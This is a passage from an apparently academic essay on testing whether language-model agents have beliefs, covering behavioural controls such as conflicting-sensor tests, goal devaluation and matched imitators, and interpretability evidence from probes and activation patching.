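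The experimenter can lower the 80 per cent by controlling what the documents contain. Suppose they state only that an invented date library counts weeks from Wednesday, with no examples of its use and no mention of people who deal with it. The experimenter then gives an agent a scheduling program that uses this library and sends its weekly reports on the wrong day. If the agent goes straight to the lines that call the library and adjusts the starting day, it did not copy this fix from the documents or from any programmer's use of the library. It may have learned from programmers how to connect a fact about a library with a fault in a program. But to make the connection here, it would need to represent this particular fact, and the fact would have to guide its action.

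Being able to switch such a fact on and off in the same model would be useful. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) takes a step toward this by training a model on synthetic documents, each paired with a prompt that contains the relevant fact. The trained model sticks to facts in its prompt better than an ordinary model does, but it abandons them under push-back more easily than facts implanted by separate training, which used 10,000 documents per fact. The method is also weaker as a test of belief because it trains the model to behave as if anything in that part of the prompt were true, which comes close to training it to show the marker.

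### Training without human demonstrations

The sceptic's second premise would not apply to an agent that had learned nothing from people. Some systems can be trained this way, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies a similar idea to ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, such as moving every object one square to the right, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The paper's system, CompressARC, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. Networks trained only on ARC-AGI puzzles have reached 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 87.5 per cent for a system built on a language model.

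These results show that a system can work out some hidden rules without learning from human text, but the puzzles differ from the error-log case in two ways. They do not change while the solver works on them, so it never has to look in one place, find nothing and look elsewhere. People also designed the puzzles and supplied the correct answers in the training set, so a network trained on the whole set reproduces human solutions, but not the way people search for them.

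Language-model agents can only partly meet this condition. Developers can skip supervised fine-tuning and go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which removes the demonstrations but not the human text used in pretraining. That text also provides much of the behaviour that reward then strengthens. *ExecCritic* found that even a pretrained model may make little progress from reward without demonstrations.

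Without pretraining, an agent would have to find successful behaviour by chance. This is possible in a simple game with half a dozen keys, but an agent that writes commands at random will hardly ever write a valid one, let alone repair a program. Training from nothing is therefore practical mainly for agents unlike language-model agents. Convincing evidence of belief in such an agent would show that reward can produce beliefs without human examples, but not that a coding agent's search comes from reward rather than from text.

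Developers could still measure how often a marker appeared before reinforcement learning. If they run the pretrained model on 1,000 tasks and it never rechecks a file after a later error message casts doubt on that file, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than 0.3 per cent of attempts. If the behaviour is common after training that included no demonstrations of it, ordinary imitation is a poor explanation of its frequency. The pretrained model may already have had the ability and needed only a different prompt to show it, so the developers should also try prompts that encourage careful work. A model trained only on text from before 1913 would make the comparison stronger, if it were capable enough to learn from reward.

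The sceptic can then appeal to the third premise and say that reward has only given the agent a habit of returning to the file whenever a certain kind of message appears, like the rat's habit of pressing the lever. To answer this, an observer would have to find out whether the agent's action still depends on its results.

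## Controls built into the test

Most researchers cannot influence how developers train an agent, but they can design a test in which an agent with a belief would act differently from an agent that only copies. The chimpanzee experiments with hidden food suggest how to design such a test.

Suppose a program has a fault that is equally likely to be in the date routine or in the settings. An agent has two diagnostic tools that each name one of these places. One tool is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The agent runs one tool and chooses a file to edit. It then gets the other tool's report and may switch files, but it can edit only one file and fails if it edits the wrong one.

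If the better sensor names the settings and the other names the date routine, the odds in favour of the settings are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.06} = 6,$$

or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.86. The order of the reports doesn't affect this result. An agent that gets the better sensor's report first should start with a probability of 0.9 for the settings, drop to 0.86 and keep its choice. One that gets the weaker report first should start with 0.6 for the date routine, drop to 0.14 and switch. As in the chimpanzee experiments, this pattern rules out both a habit of following the latest report and a habit of never reconsidering.

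A finer test also uses several weak sensors with independent errors, whose reports all point to the date routine. Each weak report multiplies the odds that the fault is there by 1.5, while the better sensor's report divides them by 9. Five weak reports should not outweigh the strong one ($1.5^5 \approx 7.6$), but six should ($1.5^6 \approx 11.4$). An agent that only counts reports would switch after two.

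An agent might pass even this test by copying, which here means doing what people have usually done in records that look similar. This is possible because people have written a great deal about trusting the more accurate instrument. The table lists six versions of the test, most of which separate belief from copying more clearly.

| Version | What belief predicts | What copying predicts | Tests on language models |
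|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cues | The agent follows the better sensor | The same | Yes, with reliability stated in words |
| Invented cues, with reliability learned during the test | It follows the sensor that did better in practice | No steady preference, or a preference for the latest report | Related tests of learning from feedback |
| A trusted cue made unreliable | It follows the cue with the better record, after enough practice | It follows the cue people usually trust | A related test with a familiar ranking reversed |
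| Strong evidence removed, the rest unchanged | It switches to the file that the remaining evidence favours | It keeps its choice, or reacts equally to an irrelevant remark | Yes, by degrading a text or a picture |
| Goal changed after learning | It stops using a command whose product nobody wants | It continues with the command it has used most | Apparently no direct test |
| Useless step in a demonstration | It omits the step if it can see that the step does nothing | It repeats the step | Apparently no direct test |

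### Reliability in words and pictures

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) came close to running the version with familiar cues. They gave 13 language models written scenarios in which two observers made conflicting reports. The scenarios stated that one observer had previously been right 7 times out of 8 and the other 4 times out of 8. Taken at face value, these records favour the better observer by 7 to 1. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

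This exchange moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, so it always sided with the observer who had the better record. The effect was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet when asked which observer had the better record, all six models answered correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. A model can therefore report which source is more reliable without this affecting its choice. Some models relied on less relevant features. Changing the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2.

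GPT-5.4 largely ignored the track records but responded to whether reports were independent. When two people reported the same thing, Zhang and colleagues varied whether their reports came from one observation or two, and this moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points. Six copies of one sensor's report should likewise count as one report, and an agent that counts them as six has not understood where its evidence comes from.

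Copying could explain GPT-6 Sol's perfect result, because the scenario states the track records and advice to trust the source with the better record is common in human text. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a prompt can easily create this marker. When they added a general principle for weighing evidence to an organised summary of the facts, the effect of exchanging the records rose by 39 points in one Qwen model and 47 in another. A test for belief should therefore leave such principles out of its instructions.

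A test can also show the model how reliable a source is instead of stating it. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four open models a question, such as the colour of the sky, with a passage that supported one answer and a picture that supported another. They blurred the picture and replaced words in the passage at random, each at six levels. The models shifted gradually towards the source that remained more legible.

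Barua and colleagues predicted these shifts with the equation

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the model's log odds between the passage's answer and the picture's answer when it has both sources. $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage and the picture each move these log odds on their own, and $\pi_0$ is the model's starting preference. If both weights, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, are 1, the evidence adds up, as it does for the two sensors, where $\ln 9 - \ln 1.5 = \ln 6$.

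The researchers estimated the weights from cases with at most one degraded source and used them to predict cases in which both were degraded. The equation accounted for 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three models and 69 per cent in the fourth. A rule that follows whichever source makes the model more confident accounted for only 45 to 61 per cent, so the models seem to have blended their evidence. But replacing words in a passage also removes its content, so a model could lean towards the picture because the passage no longer contained an answer, without judging the passage unreliable.

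A model that is accurate with one kind of evidence may still weigh two kinds badly. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate quantities such as lengths and distances from text, pictures or both. An ideal estimator weights each source in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text but made poor use of the pictures, which a text-only test would not have shown.

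### Sensors without a reputation

A tester could give the sensors invented names, such as Tovin and Merask, so that the agent has to learn which one to trust from practice rather than from human text. The agent would first practise on 20 faults, seeing both sensors' reports each time and then learning where the fault was. Tovin would be right 18 times and Merask 12 times. The tester would swap the names in other runs, so that an agent that merely preferred the sound of one name would do no better than chance.

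A single pair of names would not be enough. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate language models should borrow precautions from animal research. They describe an experiment in which chimpanzees learned to choose the picture that matched a sample. The chimpanzees were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate responses rather than a general rule. Pigeons in a similar experiment memorised their responses when there were 24 pictures, but used a rule when there were up to 768. A tester should therefore use hundreds of pairs of sensors, and include some in the final test that were not used in the agent's training.

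*Position* followed this advice in experiments on a simpler form of inference. GPT-4o received statements that A was bigger than B, B was bigger than C and so on, and then compared two of the items. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the items were animals in their true order of size, and 92 per cent when they were random strings. Accuracy fell to 78 per cent when the prompt reversed the true order, so that, for example, a mouse was bigger than an elephant.

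In a harder version, the researchers never stated the order. GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and learned from feedback which choice was correct. It mastered the individual pairs within three to five trials but was right only 40 per cent of the time on new combinations, roughly the same as chance. We would expect this decline from a model that depends on familiar wording. However, the feedback gave little indication that the words had an order, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model.

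The sensor test is sharpest when it reverses the usual reliability of two cues. The tester could make a project's official test suite right 60 per cent of the time and anonymous comments right 90 per cent of the time. If the two disagree after practice, an agent that is copying should trust the test suite, while one that relies on the practice record should trust the comments. But an agent with beliefs also has background knowledge, and 20 practice faults may not justify giving it up. Suppose its earlier experience is equivalent to seeing test suites be right 90 times out of 100 and comments 50 times out of 100. After 20 practice faults, its estimates should be 102 out of 120 (85 per cent) for the suite and 68 out of 120 (57 per cent) for the comments, so an agent that still trusts the suite has not failed the test. After 200 faults, the estimates should be 70 per cent for the suite and 77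 per cent for the comments, and the agent should trust the comments.

### Taking the evidence away

In the chimpanzee experiment with the stone and the leaf, the researchers removed the reason for a choice without giving the animal a reason for the alternative. A tester could do the same with an agent that has chosen the settings by telling it that the better sensor examined an old copy of the program. That leaves only the weaker report, so the probability that the fault is in the date routine rises from 0.14 to 0.6, and the agent should switch to the date routine. In comparison runs, the tester would say that the sensor had printed an old copy of its manual. The agent should then stay with the settings, because this remark sounds equally worrying but has no bearing on the fault.

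People also write about outdated copies, so the test is stronger if the agent has to learn during practice what discredits a report. For instance, Tovin could be accurate only when it prints a blue label. If the agent later discovers that the label on a decisive report was green, it should abandon that report, even though it could not have learned from human text that green labels are a problem.

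Unlike researchers who study animals, testers can return an agent to exactly the same point and run it again with one line of the record deleted. But the record also contains the agent's first choice, which can influence the next one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language-model agents (0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters) repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail, because models tend to copy what is in their context. The effect may be much weaker in larger models. A tester can check for this copying by deleting the first choice from the record in half the runs. If the agent keeps the settings only when its earlier choice is visible, copying is a better explanation than belief.

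### Changing the goal

An agent that rechecks a file out of a habit formed by reward might pass every version so far. The devaluation test that researchers use with rats is better suited to detecting such habits. Suppose an agent practises with two invented commands, `dorn`, which produces crash reports, and `pell`, which produces timing reports. A user wants both kinds of report, and the tester arranges the practice so that the agent uses `dorn` three times as often. The user then says she has all the crash reports she needs, and the agent may issue ten more commands without seeing their results.

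If the agent pursues the user's goal and believes that `dorn` produces crash reports, it should stop using `dorn` and keep using `pell`. If it only continues the pattern in its record, it should keep using `dorn` most of the time. The tester hides the results for the same reason that rats get no pellets during the test. The second command, like the rat's second action, shows whether the announcement merely disrupted the agent's work.

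Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this kind on a language model. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) adapted nine laboratory tests for rodents into text-based worlds and ran 13 models on them without explaining the goal of each test, but it did not include a devaluation test. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent for random actions and a rough reference value of 78.9 per cent for rodents. A simple learning program that stores the value of each action in a table failed all the mazes, but it reached 98 per cent in a chamber with two levers and 100 per cent in a task that required avoiding an unpleasant stimulus. An agent's success in such tasks is therefore poor evidence that it has beliefs about what its actions bring about.

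*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examines whether models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. It proposes reversing the rewards after a model has learned a task. This could also test for belief, but only if the model has to choose before it experiences the new rewards. Otherwise, the new rewards could train a new habit.

It is harder to choose a reward for a language model than for a hungry rat. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work better for outcomes they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, translations and other texts under pairs of prompts that differed only in what success would bring, such as saving the lives of people from a particular country. Judges who could not see these consequences compared the texts. The models' preferences did not reliably become incentives. So if a test devalues an outcome that a model supposedly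 prefers and the model ignores the change, it might never have cared about the outcome. A goal stated by the user is a safer choice, because developers train agents to pursue such goals.

Psychologists also use tests that introduce a goal only after learning. In Edward Tolman's experiments, rats explored a maze without food and improved abruptly once he put food in it, so they had apparently already learned the layout. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) applies this design to models that solve mathematical problems and operate graphical interfaces. Habits strengthened by reward can't explain what an agent learned before there was a reward, although they could explain what a pretrained model already knew.

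Passing a devaluation test would not show what kind of representation the agent has. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an animal that plans with a model of its surroundings would pass, and so would one that only stores predictions of the states that usually follow each action. The difference matters less here, because a stored prediction that guides the agent's choice can function as a belief, as a rat's learned association can.

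A bigger concern is that a model may pass such tests by copying people who pass them. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another. When a reward follows a rare transition, someone who understands the odds should switch to the other first choice, because it is more likely to lead back to the reward. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, could learn to switch just because people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore examines whether Centaur has the mechanisms the task requires, including memory and a representation of the transitions, rather than relying only on how well it matches people.

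### Useless steps

Showing an agent a demonstration can reveal whether it only copies actions or understands what they achieve. Suppose the demonstration shows an engineer running the better sensor, emptying a cache and then editing the file that the sensor named. Emptying the cache doesn't help the repair. The agent can read the script and see this in half of the runs, but the script is hidden in the other half. The instructions ask for as few commands as possible. An agent that acts on beliefs about the script should skip the step when it can read the script, but might sensibly keep it when it can't. An agent that only copies would keep the step in both cases.

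Developers train agents to follow examples, so without the request for few commands, an agent might repeat the step because it takes the demonstration as an instruction, as children may have done with the puzzle box. Omitting the step doesn't necessarily show that the agent understood it either, because engineers often skip pointless commands. The cache should therefore have an invented name and an effect that the agent can discover only by reading the script.

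No one seems to have published a test of this design, but one of Bugaud's results suggests it would be worth running. Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded in 46.7 per cent of trials with the ordinary prompt and in 29.6 per cent when the prompt included example trajectories. Bugaud suggests that the model may have mimicked the examples instead of adapting to new surroundings. With only 15 trials per task, the size of the drop is uncertain, and the longer prompt could have caused some of it.

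### A second model that only imitates

All these tests need an estimate of how often an agent without the belief would pass. A matched imitator, a second model trained only to reproduce the tested agent's behaviour, could provide one. The design can borrow from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether language models have access to facts about themselves that another model can't learn by observing them.

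Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as their second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Greater general ability does not explain Llama's advantage, because GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama predicted them (49.4 to 36.6 per cent). A shortage of examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2 per cent, even with more examples.

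To test for belief, the experimenter would record the agent's actions on thousands of ordinary tasks with familiar cues and train a different model of similar ability to reproduce them. The imitator should match the agent on new tasks of this kind before the comparison begins. The experimenter would then test both models with reversed cues, discredited reports and changed goals, none of which appear in the recordings. As in Binder and colleagues' experiment, the experimenter should also repeat the comparison with the models' roles swapped and check whether more recordings help the imitator.

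If the agent and its imitator do equally well, a model can learn to show the marker from records of the agent's ordinary behaviour. The imitator may have learned a rule that works without any belief, or it may have acquired the capacity to form beliefs about faults. We can't tell which from the marker, so an observer with no other evidence should return to their initial probability.

Binder and colleagues found a similar result when they tested whether Llama could predict if it would change an answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, which had only learned from Llama's behaviour, was correct 76.5 per cent of the time. Llama may or may not have consulted its own states to make its predictions.

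If the agent does much better than the imitator, the marker is stronger evidence of belief, provided that the imitator isn't simply worse at the work. An imitator that gets lost in a long file would fail for reasons unrelated to belief. The experimenter should therefore include tasks that are just as long and difficult but contain no conflicting or discredited evidence. The agent and the imitator should perform about equally well on these tasks.

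*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 as a baseline for people. Both read stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away, and were asked where the owner would look for it. GPT-3 was right 74.5 per cent of the time and people 82.7 per cent, excluding many participants who failed attention checks. The owner's knowledge still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for GPT-3's probabilities, so those answers depended on something that GPT-3 had not fully captured. The same analysis could show whether a sensor's reliability helps to predict an agent's choices after accounting for its imitator's predictions.

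### How much evidence the controls restore

In the earlier example of an agent that could have learned the marker from human data, seeing the marker raised the observer's probability only from 0.2 to 0.22. Suppose a reversed cue lowers the probability of the marker without the belief from 0.8 to 0.2, and a believer still passes with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.125, and

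$$P(B \mid M) = \frac{1.125}{2.125} \approx 0.53.$$

This is less than the 0.69 in the animal example, but it is still a real change of view. The control also makes failure more informative, because a failed test now lowers the probability of the belief to about 0.03, compared with 0.11 without the control.

The figure of 0.2 needs evidence of its own. If a matched imitator passed 10 of 50 trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.33, which would put the observer's probability anywhere from about 0.67 down to about 0.41. The estimate is also too high if the imitator has acquired some beliefs, in which case the evidence for the agent's belief is stronger than calculated. It is too low if the agent has practised on similar tests and the imitator has not.

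A second control with the same ratio would raise the probability from 0.53 to about 0.84, but only if the two controls were independent. Invented sensors and a changed goal are closer to independent than two sets of invented sensors, because an agent could not use a trick for identifying the better sensor to work out which command to stop using.

### Recognised tests and copied skill

A choice between two conflicting sensors with round reliability percentages looks like an exercise from a statistics course. An agent that recognises the exercise might choose as the textbook recommends, then ignore the reliability of its tools in ordinary work. The tester can make this less likely by placing the conflict inside a longer repair task, using unrounded figures such as 87 and 58 per cent, and never mentioning evidence or belief. It would also help to run the same choice with and without the features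 that make it look like a test. If the agent weighs its evidence only when those features are present, its choices in the test are weak evidence of what guides it elsewhere.

After the test is published, agents become more likely to recognize it over time. Developers could also train agents on imitations of the test, as with ARC-AGI-3, even if the particular sensors and commands stay private.

An agent's failure can also mislead a tester. In *CheeseBench*, one model's success rate ranged from 20 to 57 per cent depending on settings such as how many past observations it could see. One principle in *Position* is to adapt a test to what its subject can handle, as one would for an animal with poor eyesight. If the harness deletes the practice results, an agent's failure to use them does not show that the agent is indifferent to evidence.

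Even an agent that passes every version may have learned how to weigh evidence from human writing, such as statistics textbooks, court judgments and reports of engineering failures. None of the controls rules this out. As with other copied capacities, the human origin of this skill is no reason to deny that the agent has beliefs. But one agent might estimate where the fault is and act on that estimate, while another works out what a careful engineer with the same reports would do and imitates that. The two would behave alike, because a careful engineer would make the right choice in every row of the table. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to find out what changes inside the agent when a sensor loses its credibility, and whether that change makes the agent switch files.

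## Evidence from inside the agent

A language model can learn from human text how a frightened person talks or how a careful engineer searches. Birch argues that it cannot play-act its own architecture, the arrangement of parts that process its information. He therefore wants tests for consciousness to examine architecture as well as behaviour, and *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* agrees.

*Is it possible to identify phenomenal consciousness in artificial systems* (Farisco and Evers, 2025) reviews five strategies for finding consciousness despite the gaming problem. Farisco summarises them on the blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics.

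| Strategy | What researchers look for | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-based | Features that theories of consciousness require | Many of the theories have empirical support | Researchers have to choose among the theories |
| Life-based | Signs that the system is in some sense alive | All known conscious systems are biological | It may rule out other kinds of consciousness from the start |
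| Brain-based | Features of the human brain that are crucial for consciousness | It leads to specific tests | It may miss consciousness unlike our own |
| Consciousness-based | What human and other biological forms of consciousness share | It does not assume that the human form is the only one | Comparing all these forms may be harder than the original problem |
| Indicator-based | Features that people tend to agree go with consciousness | It is neutral between theories | The features come from living things and may not suit AI |

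Farisco and Evers recommend combining the strategies and collecting as many indicators as possible. An imitator could show many behavioural markers at once, so structural indicators probably add more evidence than further examples of behaviour.

Belief is easier to look for because, as defined here, it has a specific function. A coding agent should have an internal state that changes with the evidence about the fault and, together with the task, determines which file the agent edits. The architecture alone can't reveal this state, because the architecture doesn't change when the agent reads the error log. Researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token.

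Birch's argument applies less clearly to activations. Developers choose the architecture, but training shapes the activations. Training on human text could produce states that represent what programmers believe. However, human text contains no activations for a model to copy, and ordinary training doesn't reward activations for looking convincing to researchers. That could change if developers trained models against the tools researchers use to read activations.

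### Reading a state and changing it

To probe a model, researchers record its activations in many situations and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about each situation from the activations. They then test the probe on new situations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe might compute the answer from information that the model never combined. A linear probe is less able to do this, because it only computes weighted sums of the activations.

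In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether its output changes. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another.

Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate both techniques with Othello-GPT, a small model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but non-linear probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When researchers changed the encoded position, the model predicted moves legal in the changed position. A later study got the same results with linear probes, but only after classifying pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

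Internal maps can also be incoherent. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. Researchers reconstructed a street map from its predictions and found it full of impossible streets. The model also did badly when they introduced unusual detours. In the same study, an Othello model that learned from random games passed tests of coherence, while one that learned from human championship games, where good players reach only a small fraction of the possible positions, did not. An agent that learned from programmers' records might similarly represent common faults well and unusual ones badly.

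### A map that predicts some mistakes

Van Duijn and colleagues list no probing or intervention studies of world models in agents carrying out tasks. Two studies of GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes begin to fill this gap. In the study where the agent picked up useless keys, Arghal and colleagues also compared its moves with optimal moves and tried to decode its internal map of the maze.

The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the agent could see each one in full as text. It chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7 per cent in the largest. The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason, and trained probes to identify what was in each square. A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. In 11 by 11 mazes it was right 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The resulting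 map often showed the agent or the goal in several neighbouring squares, but the probe's best guesses were on average less than two steps from the true positions, even in the largest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues worked out which moves would have been best if this map had been correct. On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes in the real maze would have been best moves in a maze that matched the map. If the map shows what the agent believed, these moves were sensible but based on a wrong idea of where things were.

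An incorrect map would also fit some mistakes by luck. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is best, so a random map would fit about 25 per cent of the mistakes. The probe's map fitted 37.4 per cent. In mazes with few walls, two moves are often equally good, so a random map might fit about half of the mistakes, but the probe's map fitted 88.4 per cent. The probe's map therefore seems to predict mistakes, though less well than the average suggests.

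Overall, the agent's moves matched the real maze better (about 87 per cent) than the map (82.5 per cent), which is unexpected if the agent was acting on the map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happened because they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves matched the map better than they matched the real maze. This is weak support for their explanation, because allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct.

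Their preliminary interventions did not show that the agent used the map. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probe had read the map had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the action. Patching every layer at the maze tokens is much like showing the model a different maze, so it reveals little about an internal map.

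The agent could also see the entire maze, so it had no hidden facts to form beliefs about. Arghal and colleagues tried covering unexplored squares with fog, which makes the task more like searching for a bug. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for known dead ends, and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly. The researchers left this version for future work.

### When the action does not follow the belief

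In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up on this research by studying 200 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B at a single 9 by 9 maze with a key and a locked door. They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They compared the model's state and its choice of move before and after it reasoned.

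| Measurement | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about the door | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe gives the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe gives a position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

The gap measures how much worse the agent's move is than the best move, given what the probes say it believes:

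$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right].$$

Here $q$ gives the probability of each state $s$ according to the probes, $a$ is the agent's move, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that move leads to from $s$. The function $g$ estimates how much the agent values that resulting state. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent is in one square and 0.2 that it is in another. Moving up leads to a state worth 2 from the likelier square and 0 from the other, for a weighted average of 1.6. Moving right leads to states worth 1 and 3, for a weighted average of 1.4. If the agent moves right, the gap is 0.2.

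Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. But the loss of precision may explain part of the increase in consistency. When the probes spread their probability over many squares, the average values of the moves tend to move closer together, so a bad move looks less bad. A broader measure that also includes losses due to uncertainty about the state fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

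Another weakness is the estimate of what the agent values, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from the agent's own moves. In states not used to fit them, the estimated values predicted 29.2 per cent of the moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A large gap could therefore mean that the estimated values are wrong rather than that the agent acted against its beliefs.

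Simpler evidence comes from three cases in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers separately asked the model about the same position, it correctly answered that a wall blocked the way. They point out that it may have worked this out only when asked. People also sometimes act against what they know, so the agent may still have beliefs, but these cases show that a correct answer or a successful probe is not enough to establish that a belief guides the agent's action.

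The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings while it was reasoning. In the cases they examined, its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these. The questions were about nearby walls, the key and the door, all of which the model could read directly from the maze. The model could change its route without forming a new belief about any of them.

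Changing the model's written reasoning strongly affected its moves. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move associated with the substituted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Changing the model's activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than an equally large push in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

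Neither intervention specifically targeted a belief. The transplanted reasoning contained both descriptions of a maze and conclusions about where to move. For the activation edits, the researchers selected activations that indicated how decided the model was rather than where it thought it was. A better test would insert a false statement that a door is open, or change only the activations that encode the agent's position, and check whether the agent takes a route that fits the change.

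### Whose belief a representation encodes

Suppose a probe of a coding agent's activations indicates that the fault is in the date routine. The probe could be detecting what a typical programmer would believe after reading the log, what someone mentioned in the project believes, or what the agent itself relies on. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which Zhu and colleagues probed the activations of two small language models given stories about characters with false beliefs. Changing the representations of belief changed the models' answers. Even a successful intervention may therefore affect only what a model says about a character.

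To separate these possibilities, an experimenter needs a case where the beliefs differ. Suppose the log contains evidence of a fault in the date routine, a colleague has blamed the network code in a comment, and the agent has read a note about last week's change to the settings. The experimenter would train probes on other projects to find each kind of representation, then change one representation at a time.

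| What the representation encodes | Location of the fault | What changing it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| What a typical programmer would believe | Date routine | The agent's prediction of where most programmers would look |
| What the colleague believes | Network code | Its prediction of what the colleague will say next |
| What the agent relies on | Settings | The file it edits and the memo it writes |

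If an experimenter changes the agent's representation of what a typical programmer believes and the agent then edits a different file, the agent is probably imitating a typical programmer. If the experimenter changes the agent's representation of what a colleague believes and only its prediction of the colleague's comment changes, the agent is keeping that belief separate from its own.

An intervention might also affect the action directly, without changing a belief. The experimenter could check for this by giving the agent two tasks in which the same belief leads to opposite actions. One task is to edit the faulty file, and the other is to copy every file except the faulty one. If the intervention makes the agent believe that the fault is in the date routine instead of the settings, the agent should edit the date routine in the first task and leave it out in the second. An intervention that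 merely makes the date routine more prominent would probably lead the agent to copy it too. The experimenter should also try random changes of the same size, as Okcu and colleagues did, to rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect.

It is harder to identify an agent that imitates a careful engineer who has the same evidence it does. The experimenter could tell the agent that the engineer has not seen the note about the settings. If the agent represents its own belief and the engineer's separately, the two should now differ, and the experimenter could change each one to see which guides the agent's choice of file. If the agent has only one estimate of where the fault is, and that estimate guides both its repairs and its memos, the estimate meets the definition of belief, even if someone prefers to attribute it to an imaginary engineer.

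### Evidence that people can interpret in opposite ways

Birch points out that architectural evidence for consciousness can lead people to opposite conclusions. One theory associates consciousness with a global workspace, which makes information available to many specialised processes at once. If researchers found a global workspace in a language model, supporters of the theory might conclude that the model was conscious, while others might conclude that a global workspace is not enough for consciousness.

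The same disagreement can arise over belief. Suppose researchers find a state that tracks the evidence about a fault and guides the agent's repairs. Someone who thinks beliefs must also aim at truth could deny that the state is a belief. If the researchers find no such state, an interpretationist could still say the agent has the belief.

This objection does less damage to claims about belief than to claims about consciousness. Such a state is a belief in the sense used here, and anyone who denies this is using a stricter definition. Finding one would also matter to an interpretationist, because it would help predict what the agent will do in untested situations. By contrast, two people could agree about everything a global workspace does in a language model and still disagree about whether the model feels anything.

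Failed searches are a greater problem. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white pieces on Othello-GPT, they might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the board. A failed intervention is ambiguous too, because a model may store the same information in several places and use a copy that the researchers did not change. Failure to find a belief inside an agent should therefore count as evidence against the belief only to the extent that the method would probably have found it if it existed.

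### Combining the two kinds of evidence

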